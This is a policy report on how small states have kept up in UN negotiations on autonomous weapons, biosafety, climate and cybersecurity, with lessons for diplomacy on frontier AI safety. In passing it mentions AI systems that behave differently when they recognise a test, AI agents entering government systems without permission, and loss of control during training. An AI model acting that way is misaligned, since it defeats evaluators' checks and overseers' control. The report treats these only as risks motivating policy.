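Most of the change in the vote totals comes from attendance. In December 2023, 167 states voted in the Assembly, compared with 177 in committee a few weeks earlier. In each vote, between 90% and 93% of the states voting were in favour. So the campaign won over few more governments after 2023, but it kept the same large group together while asking for more. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) calls the first to include all states. The 2026 resolution called for states to negotiate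 an instrument.

The move to New York mattered for small states. Only 128 states have ratified the weapons convention, so about a third of the UN's members are outside it, and some small states have no mission in Geneva, where it meets.

The 21 original sponsors of the 2025 draft, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), also included small states: Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Tonga. Sponsorship is better evidence of attention than a vote, because somebody in the mission or the capital has to read the text and agree to put the country's name on it. In 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 drafts, and delegations requested 160 separate votes on whole texts or parts of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). With so many votes, a diplomat who votes yes may be following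 her regional group on a draft she has barely read.

Campaigners gave missions material to use at particular meetings. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) sent out a briefing in several languages, with a calendar for the rest of the year and advice for states on each step. For that month's expert talks, it told states to resist any weakening of the draft report. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), issued the same month, explains the weapons in plain terms and identifies the November conference as the chance to start negotiations. Neither document would teach an official much about how the technology works, but an official with four other subjects to cover probably benefits more from knowing which meeting matters and what to ask for there.

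### The talks after November 2026

A group of government experts had worked for three years on the elements of a possible agreement. Their mandate allowed only 10 days of meetings a year, which Stop Killer Robots criticised at the time in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). When the group finished in early September 2026, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations. Seventy of these were parties to the weapons convention, a majority of its members.

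The experts' report affirms that states need human judgement and control to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the report. The final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons. These missing topics are the ones closest to AI safety. A rule that covers only how soldiers use a system does little to address whether its makers tested it.

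The review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand had proposed opening negotiations. Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should be binding, and they will still decide by consensus. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that more than 95 states supported a treaty during the conference.

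The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described the mandate as "pushing the can down the road", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now work on an actual instrument, but any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can veto it.

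There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so no state has had to change anything to comply with one. The debate may have led some governments to change their policies on these weapons, but the votes do not show it. Activists say that armed forces in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets independently.

The seven countries behind the proposal also came from too few regions. Four belong to the UN's group of Western European and other states, three are Latin American, and none is African or Asian. This could have been fixed, because the 2025 resolution had sponsors from all five regional groups, so there were willing partners elsewhere. A broader group would not have overcome a Russian veto, but it would have made the proposal harder to describe as the project of a few familiar countries.

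A less-involved state could even have presided over the conference. The Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate the president, and the right passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggests that it was hard to find a willing delegation because some states had used procedural arguments to block earlier meetings. A Swiss ambassador eventually presided. A small mission would have been sensible to hesitate, since procedural disputes also prevented this conference from carrying out its formal review. It would have needed an experienced lawyer and a second diplomat before accepting.

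### Treaties without the great powers

After the failure in 2021, diplomats told reporters that a ban would do little if dozens of states without autonomous weapons adopted it but the producers did not. Campaigners wanted a separate process, as with landmines. Five years later the same choice remains, and treaty supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly.

They seem to have enough votes. In 2016 the Assembly opened negotiations on the nuclear ban although 35 states voted no, and no more than six have ever opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly. But supporting a resolution that mentions negotiations is easier than sending a delegation to a conference that the United States and Russia are boycotting. In September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, far fewer than the 163 that voted for the resolution in October, even allowing for the states outside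 the weapons convention. Many supporters also want the producers to take part and would accept a weaker text to keep them involved.

Support falls when a resolution makes a direct demand of powerful states. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. The one on military AI in general, which arranged more discussion, passed by 167 votes to 5, and the one on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6. The third, which demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, passed by only 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, although all three had said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently accepted the principle but did not want the Assembly to impose it.

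The value of a treaty that the producers don't join depends largely on whether its members can reduce the harm themselves. Mines injured people in states that joined, and those states could clear the mines. Nuclear weapons also threaten people in member states, but other governments control the weapons. Autonomous weapons are in between. A treaty could stop its members from buying them and might make them less available to armed groups, but it would not stop a major power from using its own.

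National and regional rules can address some risks from frontier AI but not others. Ghana can set rules for the AI systems its own banks buy, and an agreement with its neighbours could help. But if a company in California loses control of a system during training, Ghana could suffer the consequences without having had any say in the matter, like a non-nuclear state in a nuclear war.

### How far frontier AI resembles these weapons

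Landmine campaigners could introduce ministers to people who had lost limbs to mines. AI also has victims, such as children depicted in sexualised deepfakes and families who blame a chatbot for a death, and some are willing to speak. But a catastrophic loss of control has not yet happened, so there are no survivors to testify about one. The nuclear campaign is the closer comparison, because most of the harm it warned about had not happened either. However, it could draw on survivors of two bombings and communities near test sites, and physicists could predict what a warhead would do to a city. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a misaligned AI system would do. The nearest substitute is evidence from laboratory tests and incident reports.

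States would also lose far more by giving up AI. A landmine costs a few dollars, and the ICRC could argue that armies hardly needed it. Most states that joined the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. But many less-involved states hope AI will improve their clinics, farms and schools, so a call for a general ban would probably drive them away. It would also confirm their suspicion that rich countries want to keep the benefits for themselves.

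The autonomous weapons campaign offers a way around this. It calls for a ban on some systems, such as those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and rules for the rest. A state can support that and still buy a drone to survey its crops. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, is similarly narrow. The difficulty is finding a limit that binds frontier developers without restricting anything a health ministry wants. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission might do both.

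Compliance with an AI agreement would be much harder to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Private companies make most frontier models, whereas the weapons campaigns could address governments that owned the stockpiles. A government that joined the agreement would therefore have to pass a law to enforce it at home and then check whether companies were obeying it.

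Companies want customers, which gives states one opening they do not have with armies. The nuclear ban forbids its members to host or assist in the forbidden activity. By analogy, states could agree not to buy an AI system whose developer refuses to report serious incidents. Companies could easily ignore one small country that did this, but they might respond to a regional group that included Nigeria or Indonesia.

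Treaties can also take many years. The landmine treaty was signed in Ottawa 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, but the nuclear treaty came to a vote more than four years after the Oslo conference and took effect three and a half years after that. If the experts on autonomous weapons finish in 2028, it will be 14 years after the first talks. AI systems will change many times in a period like that. A coalition on frontier AI should therefore ask for steps that states can take before any treaty exists, such as sharing incident reports, and its text should describe a dangerous behaviour instead of naming a type of model.

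### A core group for the next Dialogue

The same states appear repeatedly in these campaigns. Austria drafted the landmine treaty, hosted the Vienna conference on nuclear weapons and helped lead the resolutions on autonomous weapons. Mexico was in the landmine core group, hosted the Nayarit conference and joined the seven-country proposal. Costa Rica presided over the nuclear ban negotiations, hosted the Belén conference and co-led the talks that created the UN's two AI bodies. Their foreign ministries have staff who know how to run such a process, but those staff may work on disarmament and may never have met the colleague who covers AI. An adviser could begin by introducing them to that colleague.

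Five to seven states would be enough for a core group on AI safety if each of the UN's five regional groups had at least one. One state would draft a short text, and the others would take it to their regions and report the objections. For the Dialogue, the text might be the request about unauthorised AI agents suggested earlier for a single mission's statement. The core group would need to start several months before the May 2027 session, because each mission has to ask its capital for instructions. It should also include at least one state that doubts the proposal but will negotiate honestly, since other delegations are likely to raise the same objections later.

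The campaigns also show that a grant for a regional meeting should cover an official from the capital, an interpreter, and someone to turn the result into draft instructions for the missions in New York. Viet Nam's priorities for the nuclear treaty include regular regional dialogue and prominent use of survivors' testimony and science (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). A regional meeting on AI could likewise feature testimony from a local fraud investigator and evidence from a researcher who has tested AI agents.

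### Which steps transfer to frontier AI

| Step | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Form a core group from several regions | Yes | It needs a few willing missions and no AI industry |
| Hold regional meetings and issue declarations | Yes | They give diplomats a text that their own governments have accepted |
| Pay for officials from poorer states to travel | Yes | The money must arrive in time for visas |
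| Send missions a calendar and specific requests | Yes | Translate it, and update it when meetings move |
| Discuss consequences for people instead of the owners' strategy | Yes | Ask what a failure would do to a local hospital or bank |
| Use survivors' testimony and field data | In part | Available for present harms, but not for a catastrophic loss of control |
| Leave a forum where one state can block the rest | In part | Works for rules on buying and using AI; can't bind developers elsewhere |
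| Rely on stigma | In part | Companies want customers, but the public also likes their products |
| Ban the whole technology | No | These states want its benefits; propose limits on specific uses and behaviours |
| Argue that giving it up costs little | No | True of mines, but not of useful AI |
| Count and destroy stockpiles | No | Models are easy to copy, and their behaviour is hard to verify |

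## Keeping small delegations in long negotiations: biosafety, climate and cybersecurity

The weapons campaigns built up to a few large conferences, and a small mission could save its effort for those. Technical talks at the UN are usually slower. Delegates may spend years on the wording of one article, and a small state can lose its influence when its only expert changes jobs. Yet in the 1990s African governments helped write a treaty on genetically modified organisms against the wishes of the main exporters, and small island states later got a temperature limit into the Paris Agreement. African diplomats also now speak more often in the UN's cybersecurity talks, which most states could not join until 2019.

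### The African draft on biosafety

In January 2000, governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which sets rules for trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. Under its main procedure, an exporter must notify the importing country and wait for its consent before first shipping an organism intended for release into the environment.

Five groups negotiated the final text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008). The exporters (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) formed the Miami Group. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which the African Group did much to unite. The others were the EU, the Central and Eastern Europeans, and a Compromise Group that included Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Most developing countries had never worked with modern biotechnology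 and doubted that they could assess it properly, as Enright writes in *United States*.

In *Biosafety negotiations*, Egziabher describes how he came to lead the African Group. He was a biologist at Addis Ababa University when the head of Ethiopia's gene bank recruited him for the biodiversity talks in 1991, and he was still negotiating nine years later. At the first biosafety session, in Denmark in 1996, the African Group asked Ethiopia to prepare a complete draft treaty. The Third World Network, a campaign group, helped set up a workshop where African governments could amend and adopt the draft. Telephone links within Africa were so poor that the Gaia Foundation, a London charity, relayed information between delegations.

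Keeping the group united took patience. Egziabher says the head of South Africa's delegation wanted free trade in modified organisms and kept stalling the group's meetings. Other delegates wanted South Africa to leave the group, but Egziabher persuaded them to wait, and the South African government eventually withdrew its delegation head.

The draft did not become the treaty, but the group's later work on one article shows how a poor country's delegation can change a text. When talks in Cartagena collapsed in February 1999, the draft under negotiation exempted most types of modified organism, including pharmaceuticals and organisms for research, from all but two or three articles. In Vienna that September, the Like-Minded Group pointed out that the article on the Meeting of the Parties would not apply to the exempt organisms, so the treaty's members could never have discussed them. Delegates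 spent a day trying to list which articles should apply to which organisms, but the lists became unmanageable. They then accepted the group's original position that the organisms should be exempt only from the consent procedure.

Finding that flaw depended more on reading the draft closely than on having a laboratory. But Egziabher was judging his own work, and he had help from richer states. Another article of his, *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations*, says that the European Group often sounded like the Like-Minded Group. The exporters also got much of what they wanted. The protocol set a lighter procedure for grain used for food, animal feed or processing than for seeds, and the United States has never joined it.

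The group also depended heavily on one person. In the last days at Cartagena, Egziabher, a professor with asthma, slept two or three hours a night and kept negotiating, while the Miami Group had to replace its negotiator. Advisers should not plan on one person having that much stamina.

### What the biosafety programme left behind

States that joined the protocol needed laws, procedures and trained staff. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran a project to help 123 countries prepare them, mostly with money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental work in developing countries. The project spent about $47 million, or roughly $380,000 per country, according to *Terminal Evaluation of the Project “Development of National Biosafety Frameworks”* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016). UNEP planned for the project to run for three and a half years from 2001, but the last country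 finished in November 2011.

Risoli and Niggebrügge estimate that 25–30% of the countries moved steadily towards a working system. Another 40–50% made some progress, for example by passing a law or naming an authority, but lacked things like regulations and procedures for handling applications. The remaining 25–30% took no significant steps after writing their framework. These broad estimates rest partly on a close look at 37 countries.

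One reason is that the project lowered its goal along the way from working systems to draft frameworks, according to an earlier finding cited by the fund's evaluation office (GEF IEO, 2017). A country could therefore meet all the project's requirements and still be unable to assess a shipment of seed. The help also worked best in countries that already had biosafety systems to build on, and worst in those that needed it most. Any programme that gives many less-involved states the same package on AI would probably have a similar result.

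By 2012, only 28 of the 147 eligible parties had taken a decision on a real application, and ten countries accounted for 93% of the decisions. An authority has nothing to decide if no company applies, so this is not entirely a failure. But without applications, its staff get no practice, and a finance ministry will find it hard to justify their salaries. Risoli and Niggebrügge rated the results as moderately unlikely to last financially, institutionally or politically. Ministries that buy AI systems every year would get more practice, which is a good reason to build AI safety into purchasing instead of creating an authority that would rarely have to act.

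### Small islands and the 1.5°C limit

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), founded in 1990, has 39 members, which divide the work of climate talks by subject. One country's delegate follows finance for all of them, another follows adaptation, and so on, while the mission that chairs the alliance coordinates the common position. A state with two delegates can therefore have its interests represented in a dozen rooms if it accepts a position it might not have chosen alone.

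The alliance has kept to its main demand for a long time. Before the Copenhagen summit in 2009, most governments that discussed a limit on global warming were considering 2°C. The alliance asked for 1.5°C because many of its members expected to lose land and fresh water at higher temperatures. In Copenhagen it got only a promise to consider 1.5°C in a later review. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

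That wording has since gained legal weight. According to the journalist Ryan Bachoo, an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice in July 2025 made 1.5°C a legal benchmark as well as a moral one. Carlon Mendoza, an AOSIS negotiator, told him at that year's climate summit that some governments had begun to use the court's language. A phrase can evidently remain useful long after the meeting that adopted it, even though average temperatures in 2024 were already more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

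Delegations that pool their work can miss a decision while they coordinate, as the small islands did at the 2023 climate summit in Dubai. Keeping 1.5°C within reach was a red line for them, as The Conversation's *How COP28 failed the world's small islands* (2023) explains, and the final text fell short of it. The president declared the text adopted while their delegates were still outside, coordinating a response. Samoa's Anne Rasmussen, speaking for the alliance, told the meeting that they had not been in the room. She got a standing ovation, but the text did not change. A group of 39 should therefore leave someone at its desk with authority to ask for more time.

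### Borrowed experts and what they cost

Island governments have relied on outside experts from the start. Lawyers from a London charity, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, advised the alliance in its first years. Mendoza works for Climate Analytics Caribbean, part of a non-profit research group. Both arrangements let small governments use specialists they could not afford to employ.

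Outside help can damage a delegation's credibility. At Copenhagen, Tuvalu's lead negotiator was Ian Fry, an Australian academic who made a tearful plea for the country's survival. Journalists soon pointed out that he lived near Canberra, far from any coast. His address was irrelevant to Tuvalu's case, but it gave opponents something else to talk about. The African Group had a similar problem in the biosafety talks, where many people assumed that a campaign group had written its draft. Egziabher insists that Africans wrote every word and that outsiders only commented.

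Lost knowledge may matter more in the long run. If only the adviser has the drafts, the contacts and the negotiating history of each paragraph, the government loses them when the grant ends. Advisers also tend to work on the subjects their funders like. There seems to be no good measure of how much AOSIS has lost in these ways, and the realistic alternative was often to have nobody in the room. But a government can reduce the damage fairly cheaply by having its own official deliver the statements and keep the files.

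Training new negotiators is the other protection. Sharma's *Caribbean Training Workshop Report* describes a three-day course in April 2024 for 22 novices from 18 countries, including ten AOSIS fellows who joined remotely from New York. ecbi, which ran the course, taught 16 negotiators from ten countries in March 2025, with sessions on procedure and a mock negotiation (ecbi, 2025). Both courses averaged fewer than two people per country, so one resignation could undo the benefit for a whole state.

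### Opening the cyber talks

The UN has discussed the security of information technology since 1998. For years the main work took place in closed groups of experts from 15 to 25 states. In September 2019 the UN held the first meeting of a working group open to every member state. *Gender in Cyber Diplomacy* (2019), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts 414 participants at that meeting, 32% of them women.

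A second open group held 11 sessions between 2021 and 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, found that between 71 and 92 states spoke at each session, and that the number rose moderately over time. The number of African states that spoke ranged from about ten to 22, and increased most in the middle years. Even the highest total is less than half of the UN's members, although the count omits states that let a regional group speak for them. Fewer states spoke in the sessions where they negotiated the wording of a report than in the general discussions.

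Several governments paid for women to attend the cybersecurity negotiations through the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, which began in 2020. The fellowship covers travel to New York and trains participants to draft statements, form a national position and negotiate. In July 2025, 40 women from 34 states had four days of training before the final session (UNIDIR, 2025).

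| Date | Fellows | Women's share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 30–35 | 42% |
| December 2021 | – | 37% |
| July 2025 | 40 | 54% |

According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the pandemic stopped the travel between the first two dates, and the programme went online. The share of women among speakers was five percentage points lower afterwards, and it passed 50% after paid travel had resumed. This is about the closest available evidence of what happens when the funding stops, but it is weak because the pandemic disrupted everybody's travel and the 2020 figure, from EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story*, may have been counted differently.

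The figures also don't measure how much the programme helped less-involved states, because a woman from Canada raises the share as much as a fellow from Malawi does. But the number of African speakers rose in the same years, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the fellowship with directly helping to broaden participation.

The programme has survived changes among its donors. It began with five, and the United States joined later, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. The United States had joined by March 2023, when *International Women's Day 2023* (2023), from GFCE, which helps to run the fellowship, listed all six governments as the fellowship's developers. The United States did not sponsor the July 2025 round, but Germany and an EU institute did, and that round was larger than the early ones. Six or seven donors are evidently safer than one, particularly as individual grants are short.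 Australia's, for example, ran from February 2022 to December 2024, according to GFCE's project page.

Singapore and the UN also run a fellowship for senior officials in charge of national cyber policy, which reaches people in capitals whom a programme for diplomats would miss. No published figures seem to separate its effect on the talks from that of the women's fellowship. Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired the second working group and sent delegations a list of guiding questions before each session. A diplomat with an afternoon to prepare could answer one question well, and the list required only some of the chairman's time.

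### Attending, speaking and changing the text

The list of the 414 people who attended in September 2019 shows that governments could send someone, but it doesn't show what those people did there.

Speaking is easier to observe, and it can increase very fast without affecting a negotiated text. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2026, up from five in 2022. Leaders give these speeches in turn and don't negotiate over them.

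Finding out who changed a text requires comparing what states asked for with what they got. Makumane and Martynova (2026) made this comparison in *Capacity-building* for one part of the second cyber group's work. In 2023 El Salvador and Malawi were among the states that wanted the UN secretariat to map existing training programmes or survey what help countries needed. The group's report that year provided for both, and the secretariat finished its map by January 2024.

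Larger requests were less successful. Kenya, India and Singapore had wanted the UN to help coordinate assistance, and the ideas under discussion included a central contact and a shared calendar of courses, but the 2022 report left these out. Pakistan, Cuba and Nicaragua asked for help to be "fair, equitable, and unconditionally available". The report kept their concern about the digital divide but dropped this wording.

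El Salvador and Malawi asked for something cheap that an existing office could do, and Britain and Estonia supported them. The group decided by consensus, so a modest request was also less likely to provoke a veto. But such requests also achieve less, and Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy* concludes that the group produced few tangible outcomes that materially improved cybersecurity.

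Where a sentence appears in a report also matters. The cyber reports had descriptive paragraphs for ideas still under discussion and a separate list of recommended next steps. When India proposed an online portal for cooperation, New Zealand and the United States wanted it only in the descriptive paragraphs. A new delegate who saw her proposal there might report a success to her capital, although no one had agreed to act on it.

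### The permanent cyber mechanism

The second working group finished in July 2025. Its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held an organisational meeting in March 2026 and its first full plenary that July. Each year it meets for one week as a plenary of all states and for a separate week in two thematic groups. After four years, states will hold a review conference. States kept the consensus rule, a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents and the existing framework of 11 voluntary norms. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that they still disagree over whether to negotiate binding rules.

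A permanent body lets officials from small delegations plan their work several years ahead, but states whose staff leave will fall further behind each year. At the first plenary, some delegations asked for simultaneous interpretation and clear timetables for the two thematic groups. EU Cyber Direct takes these requests seriously because, without interpretation and clear timetables, a small delegation may attend but be unable to participate meaningfully.

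The contact directory is the cheapest measure in the cyber process. Each state names officials whom other states can reach in an emergency. An entry is useless once the official changes jobs, so the UN regularly sends test messages to see who answers. Officials have also practised using the directory in a simulation.

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) offered to pay for some delegates to attend the July plenary, on terms set out in its *Invitation for Transmittal of Nominations for Sponsorship* (2026). It covered flights, accommodation and a daily allowance. Each state could nominate one official based in its capital, and the poorest, landlocked and small island states had priority. Nominees needed direct experience of cybersecurity and had to have contributed already to their state's work at the UN, so the fund could help a state keep an expert but not find its first one. The deadline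 was 40 days before the meeting, which left little time to get a visa.

Outside experts had a harder time getting in. Of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the plenary, 50 failed because at least one state objected. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, approached the eight objecting governments, but none changed its mind, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). A small state that relies on an excluded organisation can still bring in one of its experts by naming that person to the state's own delegation.

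### What the devices cost

| Device | Example | Cost | What happens when money or people go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled negotiators | AOSIS | Staff time, and less freedom to take one's own line | Others can cover a subject if they have the notes |
| Loaned experts | Lawyers for AOSIS | A salary, usually at a charity's expense, and some credibility | Drafts and contacts may leave with the expert |
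| Travel fund | Global Mechanism | About $5,000 per delegate (rough estimate) | The specialist stays in the capital |
| Fellowship | Women in Cyber | Travel plus two to four days of training | Women's share of statements was lower after travel stopped |
| National contact point | Cyber directory | A few hours a year | Messages go unanswered |
| National framework | UNEP's biosafety project | About $380,000 per country | A quarter or more of the countries stalled |

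The travel estimate of $4,950 assumes a return flight at $1,800 and seven days in New York at $450 a day. At that rate, bringing 40 fellows to one session would cost about $200,000, not including teaching. The amount the biosafety project spent per country would pay for around 75 such trips. That is enough to send two specialists to two meetings a year for almost two decades, though the trips would not produce a law.

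### One technology officer and the Dialogue of May 2027

If a mission in New York has one officer covering technology, and she can spend four hours a week on the Dialogue, she will have 68 hours for it in the 17 weeks from 4 January to the end of April 2027.

She should spend most of them before the session. In Geneva, states and others who wanted to speak in the thematic discussions had to sign up beforehand. According to the United Nations, those discussions were meant to produce possible priority actions for the co-chairs to consider for their summary. Consultations had begun in January 2026, six months before the session. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the new co-chairs were already shaping the next round of consultations in November. If she waits until 3 May to raise her point, the outline of the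 summary may already be settled.

Delegations don't vote on the summary or negotiate it line by line, so in this forum changing the text means persuading the two co-chairs to include a sentence. They are more likely to include one that several regions support. The experience of El Salvador and Malawi suggests asking for a piece of work that an existing body could do. For example:

*Some delegations suggested that the Panel prepare a short brief on cases in which AI agents entered government systems without permission.*

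That is weaker than requiring developers to report such cases, which she could still support in her own statement. But a brief would give delegates evidence for the stronger request at the following session. She should ask for the sentence to appear among the priority actions, because it would be easy to ignore in a general account of the discussion.

| Month | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January | Read the 2026 summary, write the sentence, get approval from the capital, and check the dates for consultations | 16 |
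| February | Find three other missions, at least two from other regions, and share out the four themes | 16 |
| March | Have an outside expert check the facts, send the text in, and see the co-chairs' teams with a partner | 20 |
| April | Sign up to speak, prepare a two-minute statement, and brief a deputy | 16 |

If the consultations start earlier than March, the February and March tasks should change places.

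She can borrow the expert from a university or non-profit for a few hours, but she should write and deliver the statement herself and tell her partners who pays the expert. A specialist from her capital would also help, particularly if Dialogue sessions run in parallel, but someone would have to request travel money by February. Fellowships are worth applying for, but she shouldn't rely on them because competition can be strong. UNIDIR's 2024 course on AI and security for women diplomats had more than 100 applicants from 56 countries for 32 places (UNIDIR, 2024).

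Of everything in the plan, she is most likely to miss the two days in May, because a vote on something else may come up. So her deputy needs the sentence, the names of the partner missions and a note of who objected and why. A partner should also have permission to read out the statement for both countries. The same note can go into the file for her successor.

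## From awareness to decisions, and how to measure the result

A state with no frontier AI company still decides which AI systems its ministries use, which official answers for them and what happens when one fails. It can do most of this without waiting for an agreement at the UN. At least six decisions are open to it:

| Decision | Example | Cost or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Name a responsible office | Kenya's cabinet committee on AI | Part of the time of one official and a deputy (rough estimate) |
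| Put conditions in public contracts | Procurement guidelines proposed in Rwanda's AI policy | A lawyer's time, plus any rise in the supplier's price |
| Report incidents | A planned database of gender-related harms from AI | A form and part of one person's time, if a cybersecurity team takes it on (rough estimate) |
| Join or create an AI safety institute | Kenya | From about $2 million at first in India to tens of millions of dollars a year in the UK |
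| Fund tests in local languages | A Ugandan study of speech recognition | About 20 hours on one specialised chip, plus staff |
| Take a joint position on red lines | The Belén Communiqué on autonomous weapons | Staff time and a regional meeting |

Kenya has gone further than most less-involved states on several of these, so it is a poor guide to how fast a ministry with one technology officer could move.

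### Offices, contracts and incident reports

A responsible office costs little, and a government can easily end up with too many. Kenya's cabinet set up a committee on 30 June 2026 to steer the national AI strategy and coordinate policy, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The OECD's entry on the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) lists the information ministry as the strategy's lead. A special envoy represents the country abroad, and the ICT Security Directorate has been explaining the progress of a separate AI policy. A bill would add an advisory committee on emerging AI risks, according to the consultancy EY (2026), and TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes a new regulator. Each of these bodies has a plausible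 role, but a foreign developer whose AI agent has just entered a Kenyan hospital's records would need a single contact.

The same bill would let people ask for a plain explanation and a human review of an automated decision, such as a refused loan. A government can put similar duties into its contracts while parliament considers the law. Segun and colleagues note that Rwanda's AI policy suggests procurement guidelines for this kind of purpose.

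Contract rules should also cover systems that donors pay for. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*). The governments could ask for 1% of that money, or $500,000, to go to independent tests.

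Those tests could begin with phrases that patients use. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a phrase that means a pregnant woman's waters have broken but translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that misses the meaning could fail to recognise an emergency. A health ministry can put 50 such phrases in a contract and refuse to pay until the supplier shows how its system handles them.

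Incident reporting can start with an existing cybersecurity team adding a question to its form about whether an AI system contributed. Thirty-nine African countries have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, so many governments already have a place for this reporting. The reporting threshold has to suit the country. New York's law on frontier AI counts an incident as critical at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which is more than São Tomé and Príncipe's annual GDP of about $822 million. A small state should also collect reports of near misses. Before treating an empty register as good news, it should check that hospitals and banks know the form exists.

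### What local-language tests cost

Computing is often the smaller part of the cost. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 chip-hours, funded by a foundation grant, to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. In another, a South African team tested how well models detect sentiment in local languages, using its institution's hardware and some rented computing. The team had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label the data. Neither project tested safety, so they show what a small team can run but not what a full safety evaluation would cost.

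Ireri and colleagues price the equipment for safety work at roughly $4,500 to $9,000 for a medium-sized open model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest ones. For commercial models, they warn that a project using 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million. But 50 million tokens cost $500 at that price, so $6,000 would cover a year at that monthly rate. A ministry that relied on their figure might abandon a project it could afford.

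Suppose a health ministry puts 500 questions to five models in three languages and gets 7,500 answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the total is 3.75 million tokens, which costs less than $40, excluding the charge for processing the questions. A nurse who spends two minutes checking each answer needs 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

The ministry can't safely leave that checking to another AI model. In a joint test by safety institutes in July 2025, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a funder offered free computing but no money for nurses and translators, the ministry would have thousands of answers that nobody had read.

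### The case for Africa-centred evaluations

Ireri and colleagues want tests that reflect African conditions as well as African languages. Most designers of safety tests work in rich countries and assume that AI systems will be used in similar conditions. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and a failure in one service can spread to others. An AI system might therefore pass its tests and still contribute to a disaster in a clinic that has no backup power and few staff to catch an error.

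Under one proposed definition, a risk is severe if frontier AI could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual output. Leading developers have set their economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. The 5% threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. This correction is sensible but changes less than it might seem to, because the developers' definitions also count thousands of deaths, wherever they occur. It mainly adds economic disasters, such as the collapse of a country's mobile money system.

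To count as a severe risk, a harm must also be sudden and must be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social effect of AI, not a severe risk, because slow harms need different methods.

Many of the harms that most concern African critics develop slowly. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes risks in a model's capabilities from risks in its deployment. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. Orembo, who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, accepts that deception and loss of human control also deserve attention.

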